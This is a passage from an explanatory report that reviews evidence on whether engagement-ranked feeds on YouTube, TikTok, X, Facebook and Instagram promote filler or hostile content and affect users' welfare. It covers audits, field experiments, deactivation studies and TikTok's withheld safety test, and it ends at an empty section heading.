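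RTTNews' *Study Finds Over 20% Of Videos Shown To New YouTube Users Are...* reports that Kapwing found 278 channels posting only slop among 15,000 of YouTube's most popular. Kapwing estimated that those channels together earn about $117 million a year, or roughly $420,000 each. Ordinary creators have also adopted AI tools. YouTube's chief executive reported that more than a million channels used them in December 2025, according to Maxwell School's *Thorson Weighs In on How People Feel About AI ‘Slop’* (2026).

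Some viewers like AI videos, but others complain about them in the comments. Michigan Public (2025) interviewed Garilao, who makes AI videos and whose channel had nearly 600,000 subscribers and nearly 500 million views. Garilao used to mind comments that called the videos slop, but now answers them with a heart emoji and thanks people for engaging. If a ranking formula gives comments a positive weight, a critical comment can help a video as much as a favourable one.

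None of this shows that ranking favours filler, because nobody outside the platforms knows how much filler is available to recommend. *Measured from the feed* (2026) estimates that all the video people generate with AI in 2026 amounts to about 1% as much footage as people upload to YouTube in a year. That 1% can't be compared directly with the 59% of a feed to measure a boost from ranking, because a feed fills its places by the clip, not by the minute. The generated clips average 6.5 seconds and the YouTube uploads average 615 seconds, so there are nearly as many generated clips as uploads. It is unknown how many of the generated clips people post or join into longer videos. TikTok could find out whether its ranking favours filler by comparing filler's share of recommendations with its share of eligible uploads, but outsiders see only the recommendations.

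## Does engagement ranking promote harmful content?

Low-effort filler mostly wastes people's time. Hostile or distressing posts may do more damage, and engagement ranking can rank them higher because of the angry replies they provoke. Most of the public research concerns anger and political hostility on Twitter, now X, where posts are mainly text and researchers can collect them with a browser extension. Researchers outside the platforms know much less about how ranking treats scams or videos about self-harm.

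### What Twitter's ranking promoted in 2023

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranked feed with a reverse-chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. The 806 participants, all American adults, installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets in their ranked feed. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all these tweets, shuffled together. They could take part up to four times, which may explain why Immorlica and colleagues report 1,730 participants for the same survey.

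For each tweet, participants reported which emotions its author expressed and which they felt on reading it. If the tweet was political, they also judged whether it showed hostility towards an opposing political group (the "out-group"). Finally, they said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. These are the differences between ranked and newest-first tweets, in standard deviations:

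| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wish to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the answers followed a normal distribution, a difference of 0.47 would mean that a randomly chosen tweet from the ranked feed was angrier than one from the newest-first feed about 63% of the time. For political tweets, the figure would be about 70%.

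Ranking also raised out-group hostility and partisanship by 0.24 each. Ranked political tweets made people feel worse about the other side, by 0.17, and slightly better about their own, by 0.08. Ranked tweets made readers feel more of all four emotions in the survey, including anger and happiness (0.12). Milli and colleagues had predicted that readers would be happier but less angry, because platforms test their rankings on whether users come back.

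Overall, people slightly preferred the ranked tweets to the newest ones, but they did not prefer the ranked political tweets. In Twitter's own experiments, the ranked feed had kept people on the site longer. For political tweets, at least, what people engaged with seems to have differed from what they said they wanted.

Angry content in a feed may reflect users' choices of whom to follow, since someone who follows angry accounts will see angry posts under any ranking. Studies of YouTube found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many people had earlier suspected YouTube's recommendations of leading them there. Comparing Twitter's ranked feed with the newest-first feed largely accounts for users' choices, because the newest-first feed shows posts from the accounts they chose. Users might still want to see the angriest posts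 from those accounts, but the survey answers are evidence against this for political tweets. Twitter's ranked feed also included accounts the user didn't follow, so part of the difference between the feeds may come from those added posts rather than from how Twitter ordered the rest.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They gave each of a user's roughly twenty tweets a score of 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user wanted less like it. They kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. This feed had more happiness and less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the one ranked by Twitter.

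But nearly all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before, and the reader saw fewer posts by political opponents, so the rebuilt feed was more one-sided. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided most of this problem. The rebuilt feed was also chosen from only twenty tweets, half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement. Real platforms could choose from far more, and might find civil posts from the other side that people would welcome.

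Asking readers whether they want more tweets like this one is a weak way to measure harm, because they may enjoy a tweet that misleads them. Averaging over posts also makes rare harms hard to detect, since the average would barely change if one post in 500 did serious damage. The finding that ranked tweets were angrier is better supported, because GPT-4's labels for the same tweets gave similar results. The audit is good evidence that Twitter promoted political anger that people said they didn't want, but weak evidence of how much that anger hurt them.

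### Newest-first is not neutral

A newest-first feed gives the most space to whoever posts most often. Earlier ranking also affects it, since people find accounts to follow through their ranked feeds.

An experiment by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2026, shows that ranking also influences whom users follow. They randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American X users to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023 (Science Media Centre Spain, *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions*, 2026). According to Nature Asia, the ranked feed made people more likely to follow conservative activist accounts, while switching from ranked to chronological had little effect on whom they followed. A long-standing user who turns ranking off will therefore still see posts from accounts that ranking helped them find.

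Both feeds also contained posts written to suit the ranking, the supply effect Clementson describes. These two influences probably led Milli and colleagues to underestimate the full effect of ranking.

The comparison could also err the other way. The *Nature* experiment found that X's ranking demoted traditional news outlets, which tend to post often. If their headlines are calmer than most political tweets, a ranked feed will look angrier partly because it contains less news. The 0.47 figure is the difference between two particular feeds during one fortnight, and neither shows what people would have seen if ranking had never existed.

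Users also disagree about which feed they prefer. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* describes a poll in which Americans favoured chronological feeds by 46% to 26%, but the heaviest users favoured ranked feeds by 44% to 38%. People who like ranked feeds may use social media more, or heavy users may get used to them.

### Replies and values on X

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examined whether X promotes posts that fit its users' values. The researchers collected the feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024. Participants filled in a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and hedonism, and a language model labelled the values expressed in each post. The researchers then measured which values made a post more likely to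 reach the user's "For You" feed, looking only at followed accounts to remove the complication of posts from strangers.

They compared these results with users' own values using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Users' values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from the accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that X's ranking promoted. Users hadn't noticed this mismatch, because the values they thought X promoted had a slightly positive correlation with their own.

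The correlation of −0.15 is weak, and it varied by party, from −0.23 for Democrats to −0.04 for Republicans. A second study by the same team found correlations of −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans, so the mismatch is well supported only for Democrats.

X's ranking promoted posts that expressed tradition, security and obedience to rules, and demoted posts that expressed caring or concern for nature. The paper appears to compare each person's values with a single set of promotion figures for all users. If so, a system that favoured traditional values for everybody would produce a negative correlation between values and promotion for anyone who puts caring above tradition, even if it had not learned what provokes that person.

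Epstein and colleagues suggest a mechanism that works through a user's own replies. The posts that participants liked and reposted matched their values (correlations of 0.22 to 0.41), but the posts they replied to did not (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). Replies made up only 6.8% of recorded actions, but the ranking weights Twitter published in 2023 strongly favoured them. A Democrat who keeps arguing with conservative posts could therefore be shown more of them, argue with those too, and be shown still more.

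This is plausible, but the evidence for it is slight. The researchers had 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, including about 65 replies. They say the mechanism still needs a causal test. Gault reports in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) that Epstein described the study as observational and gave two possible reasons for the party gap. X may have more right-wing content, or Democrats may be more willing to engage with posts they disagree with.

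Press coverage made the findings sound stronger than they were. Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes users as more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but more than 90% of the actions recorded in the study were likes and reposts, which went mostly to posts that fitted users' values. Gault's headline mentions "ragebait", although the study labelled posts by the values they expressed, not by how angry they were.

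X may also have changed since 2024. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, said the company adjusted its ranking after the results came out and cut ragebait recommendations by about a factor of ten. 凤凰网's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容* (2026) reported his statement, citing Engadget. X had not formally responded at that point, so the figure is based only on Bier's statement.

### When people arrange the feed themselves

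In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, 20 young adults built feeds for imagined users from the same 15 Facebook posts. The researchers compared these feeds with one that ranked the posts by the engagement they had originally received.

Rank-biased overlap measures how closely two ordered lists agree, giving most weight to agreement near the top. By this measure, the participants' feeds overlapped with the engagement ranking less than random selections of the posts did. If participants had ignored popularity, the overlap would have been about the same as for the random selections. They were in effect ranking popular posts lower or leaving them out, and they put trustworthy sources near the top.

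The participants' feeds also mixed political views about as evenly as the engagement ranking did. This is more encouraging than the one-sided feed that Milli and colleagues built from stated preferences, but participants may choose more balance for an imagined reader than for themselves.

The design made a large difference likely. The researchers chose the 15 posts to contrast reliable sources with conspiracy theories and hyper-partisan pages. They also excluded four people who said they wanted little low-quality news and, in an earlier test, didn't engage with it. They ranked the posts by total engagement from all Facebook users, whereas a real platform predicts what each user will do. The result shows how far apart engagement and considered judgement can be among people who already show a gap, but it doesn't measure how common the gap is.

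### Hiding toxic posts

If harmful posts increase engagement, removing them should reduce it. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 742 people who used Facebook, Twitter and YouTube on a desktop computer. A browser extension recorded everyone's normal use for two weeks, then hid toxic posts and comments from a randomly chosen group for six weeks without telling them.

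The extension used a model that predicts the share of human raters who would call a piece of text toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it might drive someone out of a discussion. The extension hid anything that scored above 0.3. This removed 7% of what the group would have seen and cut its average exposure to toxicity by 73%.

| Outcome | Change per day | Relative change |
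|---|---|---|
| Time on Facebook | −1.3 minutes | −9.2% |
| Advertisements seen on Facebook | −2.3 | −27% |
| Advertisements seen on Twitter | −0.5 | −6% |
| Time on 38 other websites | +1.8 minutes | +22% |

An index that combined several kinds of engagement across the three platforms fell slightly, by 0.054 standard deviations. Users seem to have shifted much of the lost time elsewhere, mainly to other social media such as Reddit. A platform that reduces harmful content in its feed may therefore lose users' time to a competitor that doesn't.

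When people saw fewer toxic posts, the average toxicity of their own posts and comments fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. This is direct evidence that what people see affects what they post.

An alternative explanation is that hiding any posts an engagement ranker had picked, toxic or not, would reduce engagement. To test this, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, a relative increase of 18%, even though doing so took time and earned them nothing. The researchers attribute this to curiosity.

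People may open the comments on a post without being glad to have seen it. The researchers describe someone who dislikes toxic posts but can't resist reading the argument underneath, like a user hooked by moreish content in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

Survey respondents said how much they would have to be paid to read similar posts again, as a measure of whether toxic posts left them worse off. There was suggestive evidence that they wanted more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one. Profanity made no significant difference to the amount, and respondents found the profane post more entertaining than a milder version. A ranker that promotes toxic posts may therefore promote some that people dislike and others they enjoy.

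The *American Economic Review* has since accepted the paper by Stalinski and three other researchers. The final abstract still includes the curiosity result but omits the draft's statement that engagement and welfare "are not necessarily aligned". *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with 664 desktop users, suggests that hiding toxic content can even harm users psychologically.

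The experiment shows that toxic content raises engagement at least a little, but not that platforms' rankings promote such content. Still, a system trained to predict engagement would probably learn this pattern, and the Twitter audit suggests that Twitter's did.

### Moving hostile posts down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) reordered posts on X and measured how readers felt. A browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts that expressed at least four of the eight counted as hostile, and these made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

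The study ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with changes to the feed from the fourth day on, and 1,256 people completed it. For 727 of them the researchers tested moving hostile posts far down the feed, and for the other 529 they tested adding more. Each part had its own control group with an unaltered feed. Feelings towards the other party are on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and anger and sadness are also out of 100:

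| Effect compared with control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, after the study | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, while using X | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger while using X | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while using X | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Piccardi and colleagues equate the change in warmth after the study with about three years of the recent rise in hostility between American parties. That comparison makes a small effect sound large. For the group shown fewer hostile posts, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be close to zero. The changes in anger and sadness had faded by the final survey.

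Still, the two halves of the experiment mirror each other, which would be unlikely if the results were noise. Most participants, about 74%, reported that the extension had made no noticeable difference to their experience, so few were likely to have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Repeated questions in the feed and a follow-up survey also give a fuller picture than one answer per tweet. (The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which appears in a later section, tests other ways of re-ranking feeds.)

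Piccardi and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on time spent, visits, likes, reposts or replies. This seems to conflict with the toxicity experiment, but differences between the studies may explain it. Piccardi and colleagues moved political posts for a week, while Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid rude posts and comments on any topic for six weeks. Piccardi and colleagues had also told participants to use X every day, which would hide any change in how often they chose to visit.

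The results of Piccardi and colleagues do not rule out an effect either. Participants who saw more hostile posts reposted 1.07% of what they saw, against 0.52% in the control group. That so large a difference was not statistically significant suggests that the study was too small to measure reposts well. The toxicity experiment found only a 6% drop in advertisements seen on Twitter, and Piccardi and colleagues could easily have missed an effect of that size.

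The same study also found that political posts received more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts received no more than moderate ones. This suggests that an engagement ranker would promote politics in general rather than single out hostility, and users would see more hostility because so much political content is hostile. In the Twitter audit, however, the political tweets that Twitter's ranking chose were much angrier than the newest ones, which suggests that the ranking favoured angry political tweets in particular. The two studies took place 18 months apart and measured different things, so both could be right.

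### TikTok's withheld safeguard

Platforms can run far larger tests than outsiders can, but they seldom publish them. *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (Carville, 2026) describes a confidential TikTok document from 2023 that the company handed over in a lawsuit and that is still under court seal. According to Carville, it shows that TikTok created a control group of about 15 million people, 10% of its American users, by switching off a safeguard that broke up concentrations of harmful content in people's recommendations.

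In January 2022, TikTok randomly assigned Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York State, to the control group. He died by suicide within a month. Carville reports that, according to the document, the safeguard had not applied to his account "by design". The document describes the decision as a balance between safety and measuring the effect on daily active users and other core metrics.

US senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to TikTok about the test in August 2026. Their letter (U.S. Senate, 2026) gives further details from Bloomberg's reporting. TikTok internally reviewed the 7,563 videos Nasca had watched in the last two weeks of his life and found that 73% had themes such as sadness or personal struggles, and that nearly 10% broke its own rules.

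The public can't read the document, so these facts depend on Bloomberg's account of it. The senators' letter draws on the same reporting, so it isn't independent confirmation. The claims in it that TikTok was "fixated" on engagement and presumably meant to include minors are their own interpretation. TikTok told Bloomberg that it was "deeply committed to the safety and well-being of users", but the statement Carville quotes doesn't address the experiment. A separate lawsuit in New York accuses TikTok of secret "ghost" and "placebo" experiments on thousands of children and teenagers, according to The News International's *TikTok allegedly used 'Placebo' safety tools on teens in engagement experiments* (2026).

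The senators acknowledge that testing whether a safety measure works is common practice, and without a comparison TikTok couldn't have known whether the safeguard helped. They object that the company included minors, didn't disclose the control group when it announced in December 2021 that it was testing such measures, and was interested in the effect on engagement.

The figures from Nasca's account show why a survey about individual posts can miss a serious harm. Most of the videos he watched apparently complied with TikTok's rules. A single sad video may do a viewer no harm, or even some good, but thousands of them in two weeks can be harmful. One account can't show how much of this exposure the safeguard would have prevented, or whether it would have saved his life. The relevant comparison is between the control group and the other 90% of users, both in the videos they saw and in how much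 they used the app. The senators asked TikTok for those results by 1 September 2026.

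## Are users worse off overall?

TikTok's test compared one ranked feed with another. A claim that recommender systems harm people can also mean that users would be better off with no ranking, or without the service altogether. These three comparisons can give different answers for the same person. Suppose that, on some scale of welfare, someone's evening is worth 6 with Instagram's current feed, 4 with a newest-first feed, 8 with a better ranking, and 7 without Instagram. A company could correctly say that its ranking helps this person, even though a better ranking would help more, and a critic could correctly say that the person would be better off without Instagram than with its current feed.

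Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, make a similar distinction for suggestions about where to go. A meal at a popular restaurant across town may not be worth the drive, or it may be pleasant but less so than an evening at a nearby café. They rely on simulations because nobody can observe what a user would have experienced without the recommendation, and because they think withholding recommendations at scale raises ethical and commercial problems. Their first reason holds for any individual user, but companies have withheld personalised rankings from large random groups, in one case for two years, which is enough to estimate average effects.

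### What ranking is worth to shoppers

The strongest evidence that ranking helps people comes from online shops. Economists measure a shopper's benefit by consumer surplus, which is the most the shopper would have paid for something minus what they did pay. Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov, in *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, used an experiment in which a large retailer randomly showed customers either personalised rankings or a bestseller list. Customers who saw personalised rankings searched and bought more.

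Higher sales alone would not show that customers are better off, because a shop can also sell more by promoting tempting goods that people regret buying. Donnelly and colleagues therefore estimated a model of how people search and used it to infer the retailer's objectives from its rankings. The retailer gave some weight to its own profit, yet personalised rankings still raised consumer surplus substantially. Donnelly and colleagues suggest that retailers may have a long-term interest in serving customers well enough to keep them. Uğurel and Yabe note that the gains were uneven across customers.

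An estimate of surplus assumes that people's purchases reflect what they want. *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (Korganbekova and Zuber, 2024) reports what people did after they bought something. The furniture retailer Wayfair, Zuber's employer, ran an experiment with 9 million consumers from January 2020 to December 2021. Those who saw personalised rankings were 10% less likely to return a product than those who saw bestsellers, and 2.3% more likely to buy again in the same category. People decide whether to return a chair after using it, and returning it takes effort, so returns are much better evidence of satisfaction than clicks. The experiment was also unusually long, whereas a similar one at the Chinese retailer Alibaba lasted seven hours.

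Shoppers may get less of the benefit from recommendations than retailers do. *Economic Benefits of Product Recommendations to Consumers* (Wan, Kumar and Li, 2020) describes a field experiment in which recommendations created a surplus worth 3.8% of sales. The retailer got two-thirds of it as extra revenue, and customers got the other third, about 1.3% of sales, through lower prices. Customers also searched less, viewing 0.63 fewer category pages for each recommended page they opened.

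Sellers can take back some of the gain from personalisation by changing their prices. In a study of hotel bookings, the economist Kaye estimates that personalisation raises consumer surplus by 2.3% of booking revenue if prices stay fixed, but that welfare falls once hotels adjust their prices. A likely reason is that a hotel can charge more when its listing mainly reaches people who already want that kind of hotel. An ordinary A/B test would miss this loss, because customers in both groups would face the same prices.

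These studies compare personalised rankings with bestseller lists or with no recommendations, so they don't show that a shop's ranking is the best it could be. Their findings also apply only partly to social media. Unlike most shoppers, someone scrolling through a feed may have no purpose, and they can't recover wasted time the way a shopper can return a bad purchase for a refund. The Netflix viewing study is closer to that situation, but it measured what people chose to watch, not how much good it did them.

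### Switching off a ranked feed

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told an Australian press briefing in September 2026 that engagement can fall by up to 50% when people switch to a chronological feed, and that their satisfaction scores drop sharply. He said companies, brands and publishers eventually overwhelm such a feed. Australia was consulting on a bill that would force platforms to prompt users to turn ranking off.

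In *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, Constantin (2026) objects that the bill's supporters want people to spend less time on these platforms, so Mosseri was warning them of the result they hope for. Constantin also argues that professional accounts learned to post so often because of Instagram's ranking. The first objection is fair about engagement, but it doesn't address the point about satisfaction, which concerns users directly.

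The satisfaction claim is hard to assess without figures or details of who switched and for how long. People used to a ranked feed might rate any replacement badly at first. A fall in average satisfaction wouldn't show that the bill is a mistake, because it gives users a choice. If people who like newest-first feeds chose them and everyone else kept the ranking, both groups could be happier.

An older test at Facebook supports Mosseri. In 2018 Facebook switched off most of its feed ranking for 0.05% of users, according to an internal document that the journalist Alex Kantrowitz described in the newsletter *Big Technology* in 2021. Those users engaged less and hid 50% more posts. Hiding a post is a deliberate sign of displeasure, so the increase in hidden posts is harder to dismiss than a fall in time spent.

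In *‘Lately, my algorithm is trash’* (Mineo, 2026), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives the everyday case for personalisation. He is grateful to hear about new books on behavioural economics and doesn't want to see anything about hockey or Jell-O. He worries about systems that exploit people's lack of information or their biases, such as a focus on the short term. An unranked feed would remove some of that exploitation, but also most of the useful filtering.

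### Two experiments on politics

Academic researchers worked with Meta to run the largest public tests of chronological feeds during the 2020 US election. Andrew Guess and colleagues published the results in *Science* in 2023. More than 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users agreed to take part, and a random share of them got newest-first feeds for three months. Their time on the app fell by about a fifth on Facebook and a tenth on Instagram.

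The new feeds were not clearly better or worse. On both apps they contained more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they also contained fewer uncivil posts. Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on how polarised people were about issues, how they felt about the other party, or how much they knew about politics.

Critics later pointed out that Facebook had temporarily changed its ranking around the election to reduce untrustworthy news. For part of the experiment, the ranked feed therefore contained less of this news than usual, so the comparison is limited evidence about Facebook's ordinary ranking.

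In a 2023 experiment on X, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues moved some users from a chronological feed to a ranked one and others from a ranked feed to a chronological one. Those moved to the ranked feed engaged more and became more conservative on several current issues. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favourably. Their party allegiance and hostility towards the other party did not change significantly. Users moved to the chronological feed showed no comparable shift in their opinions.

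Because of that asymmetry, a null result from the Meta experiment, which only switched ranking off, doesn't show that ranking never had an effect. If years of ranking have already influenced people's opinions and the accounts they follow, three months without it may change little. But the results for X don't prove that Facebook's ranking had influenced its users, since the two systems promote different content.

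Neither experiment settles whether users were better off. Becoming more concerned about crime doesn't in itself make someone better or worse off, and neither does keeping the same views. The political results matter for society, and people can reasonably object to a company influencing their opinions without their knowledge. But how users felt and what they thought of their feeds are more relevant to welfare, and on these measures the Facebook and Instagram reports favour ranking over chronological order.

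### How much better could ranking be?

In a 2019 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vendrov and Nixon argued that popular recommenders optimise numbers "only weakly correlated with what users care about". They estimated that people spend 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and similar services, which comes to 100 million years of human time each year. If better-aligned recommenders would make that time 1% better, users lose a million quality-adjusted life years (years lived in full health) annually under the present ones.

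The 1% was a guess, and Vendrov and Nixon said the total could easily be a hundred times larger or smaller. If it were a hundred times larger, people would lose a full year of healthy life for every year they spent on these services, which is conceivable only if most of the damage happens after they close the app.

The essay also originally said that these systems caused addiction, damaged relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalisation. In October 2021, after a reader objected, Vendrov and Nixon added a note that the evidence that recommenders directly cause concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative". They kept their main argument, which compares present systems with better ones and doesn't require present systems to be worse than having no recommenders.

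An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender replied to the essay by asking how anyone would measure whether a recommender was aligned with its users' interests. The engineer argued that people would rather have Netflix's or YouTube's suggestions than random ones, so in that basic sense the systems were already aligned. Asking users what they want doesn't solve the problem, because few of them give ratings or use customisation tools. And if following users' stated preferences made more of them cancel, it would be unclear whether they preferred not to have Netflix or the recommendations had got worse.

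Another commenter, who had tried to turn off YouTube's suggestions because they led to more viewing than the commenter wanted, wasn't sure that people prefer them to random ones. The engineer's point about measurement is harder to answer and has held up well, but beating random selection is a very low standard. The engineer also argued that Netflix earns money from subscriptions, not viewing time, so it should want to give people what they will pay for. Even if that is right, it doesn't apply to services that sell advertising, where each extra minute can bring in money whether or not the user is glad of it.

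Comparing two rankings avoids part of the measurement problem, because the measure only has to be good enough to tell which is better. Korganbekova and Zuber compared rankings by retraining Wayfair's system on poorer data. Under a rule like the Safari browser's, which can delete browsing history after seven days of inactivity, the system's predictions became nearly 50% less accurate and estimated consumer welfare fell from $25 to $20. Under a rule like the one planned for Chrome, which would have blocked tracking across websites, estimated welfare fell to $18. Shoppers who cared most about price lost most. So a moderately good ranking can be worth much less to users than a very good one, at least when they are shopping for furniture.

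The reordering experiment by Piccardi and colleagues is one of the few direct tests on feeds. Moving hostile political posts down X's feed made users less angry, with no detectable loss of engagement. *SwitchTube* presents a video app that lets people switch between a version built around search and one with recommendations. In a trial, the app improved both users' short-term satisfaction and their progress towards their own goals. Users liked starting with a search and exploring from there, instead of landing on a page of tempting videos unrelated to why they came.

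Both examples make it very likely that better feeds are feasible, which is unsurprising because few products are as good as they could be. The main uncertainty is how large the gain could be. Nobody has replaced the 1% in Vendrov and Nixon's calculation with a measured number.

### Taking a break from social media

At a trial in Los Angeles in early 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was asked about internal documents on attracting teenagers. He replied by asking why people would "keep using the product" if they felt they weren't having a good experience (Michigan Public, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026). Researchers can test this argument by paying people to stop using a product and then measuring how they feel.

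For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and three other economists recruited 2,743 Facebook users and paid a random group of them to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Deactivation freed about an hour a day, and people spent some of it with family and friends and some watching television alone. An index of their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations. They also knew less about the news and held less polarised views on policy.

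Allcott and other colleagues released a larger study in 2025, conducted around the 2020 election. People who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better on a self-reported index of happiness, anxiety and depression than people who left for only the first week. For Instagram the difference was 0.041. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a random person from the six-week Facebook group would feel better than a random person from the one-week group about 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

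These benefits are small, and the volunteers were willing to leave for a fairly modest payment. Those most attached to the services might have gained more or less from leaving. Both studies also covered the weeks before an election, when feeds may be unusually unpleasant. But the results contradict the simplest version of Zuckerberg's argument, since people kept using something that left them slightly less happy on average, and asked for money to give it up.

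One explanation is that people misjudge what social media does for them. Another is that they want things besides a better mood, such as news or family photographs. In the 2018 experiment, a typical user wanted around $100 to leave Facebook for four weeks. Facebook appears enormously valuable if welfare is measured by treating that sum as pure consumer surplus, but mildly harmful if welfare is measured only by the happiness index.

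Most participants presumably used ranked feeds, but deactivation removed everything, including messages, groups and notifications. These experiments therefore can't show how much of the effect came from ranking.

### When everyone else stays

A person who quits Instagram on their own still has friends who organise parties on it. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues tested how much this matters in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. If other students stayed, participants wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks and $55 to give up Instagram. When asked about a deactivation that would include most students at their university, they would have paid an average of $28 to have everyone, themselves included, leave TikTok, and $10 for Instagram.

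The same service can therefore look valuable or harmful depending on whether one person leaves or everyone does. In the two-system model, the value of staying away is fixed, so people who keep returning must expect to benefit from doing so. In a collective trap, the service's popularity lowers the value of staying away, so a student can benefit from opening TikTok each evening and still have good reason to wish it didn't exist. Students may have found it hard to imagine a campus without TikTok, so the exact amounts they gave are less reliable than the change from a positive to a negative value.

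A trial that removes a few scattered people from a network can underestimate either the benefits or the losses of everyone leaving. It will underestimate the benefits if those people miss out because others stayed, and the losses if they still hear news and gossip from friends on the network.

Facebook opened to American colleges one after another from 2004, which gave researchers a rare chance to measure its effect on whole communities. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used the staggered dates to show that Facebook's arrival at a college worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. They attribute this mainly to unfavourable comparisons with other students. Facebook introduced its News Feed only in September 2006, after it had reached most of these colleges. Engagement ranking is therefore unlikely to explain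 most of the harm, and a chronological feed might not have prevented it.

Short trials have a further problem because social media use is partly habitual, as the phone-use experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song showed. In the first days of a break, people may miss social media and reach for their phones out of habit, while the benefits of a new routine come later. A four-week average combines these early and later effects. It also can't show whether the pleasure of a free evening wears off by the third month, as it might. Only longer trials could measure that, and participants are harder to retain the longer a trial lasts.

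### Regret, self-control and ADHD

*Self-Control in Cyberspace* (2019) cites a survey in which 64% of smartphone users felt that they overused their devices and 60% wanted to change their habits. *SwitchTube* cites a study in which people reported failing to resist media use, including television, 76% of the time, the highest rate for any temptation. Neither figure isolates the effect of recommendations, and people had trouble turning off the television long before it was personalised.

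Regret also has to be compared with the alternative before it can count as a loss. Someone who regrets half an hour on TikTok might have regretted half an hour of television just as much. *Short-Form Videos Degrade Our Capacity to Retain Intentions* (Chiossi, Haliburton and colleagues, 2023) makes a comparison for one ability, remembering to do something later. In the study, 60 people did a task that required this, with a break in the middle. Those who used TikTok in the break did significantly worse afterwards, while Twitter, YouTube and doing nothing had no similar effect. Each of the four groups had only about 15 people. Chiossi and colleagues blame the combination of short videos and rapid changes of subject, which a newest-first feed of short videos would also have.

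Averages may hide larger harms to particular groups. In *Quantifying the Engagement Trap*, Lex (2026) surveyed 302 people with and without attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) about short-video platforms. Both groups found their recommendations relevant, but people with ADHD reported significantly more "time blindness" (losing track of time), as well as more regret after use and more emotional distress.

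A platform that judged its system by relevance would see nothing wrong with how it treats the two groups. This is a useful finding about the proxy but weaker evidence of harm. People with ADHD often lose track of time in other activities too, and the survey didn't include a comparison with television, video games or an unranked feed, so it can't show whether the recommendations caused the difference. The university's press release, idw's *Neue Studie*, goes further than this design allows when it says that the algorithms hold people with ADHD especially strongly and often lead to lost time and stress.

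From six interviews, Khan, Knijnenburg and Dixon developed a theory that personalised recommendations worsen existing difficulties with self-regulation and then damage people's relationships. *r/ADHD* (2026) analysed posts from an online forum whose members described trouble getting away from digital media. They also found that tools meant to help them demanded the effort they were supposed to save, and they felt guilty when a tool failed. This weakens the common suggestion that users who dislike a feed can simply set a limit.

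Other studies give reason to doubt that people with ADHD are especially easy to exploit. *A Comparative Study of How People With and Without ADHD* (2025) tested 135 people on "dark patterns", designs that trick users into doing something. It found that both groups were poor at recognising them, with no significant difference between the two. In *I've Become More Myself*, 32 adults with ADHD described how short videos and the communities around them had helped them understand themselves, and how they worked to curate their feeds. Some of these people could lose something they value by giving up the service, even if they would benefit from a feed that was easier to leave.

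### The Los Angeles verdict

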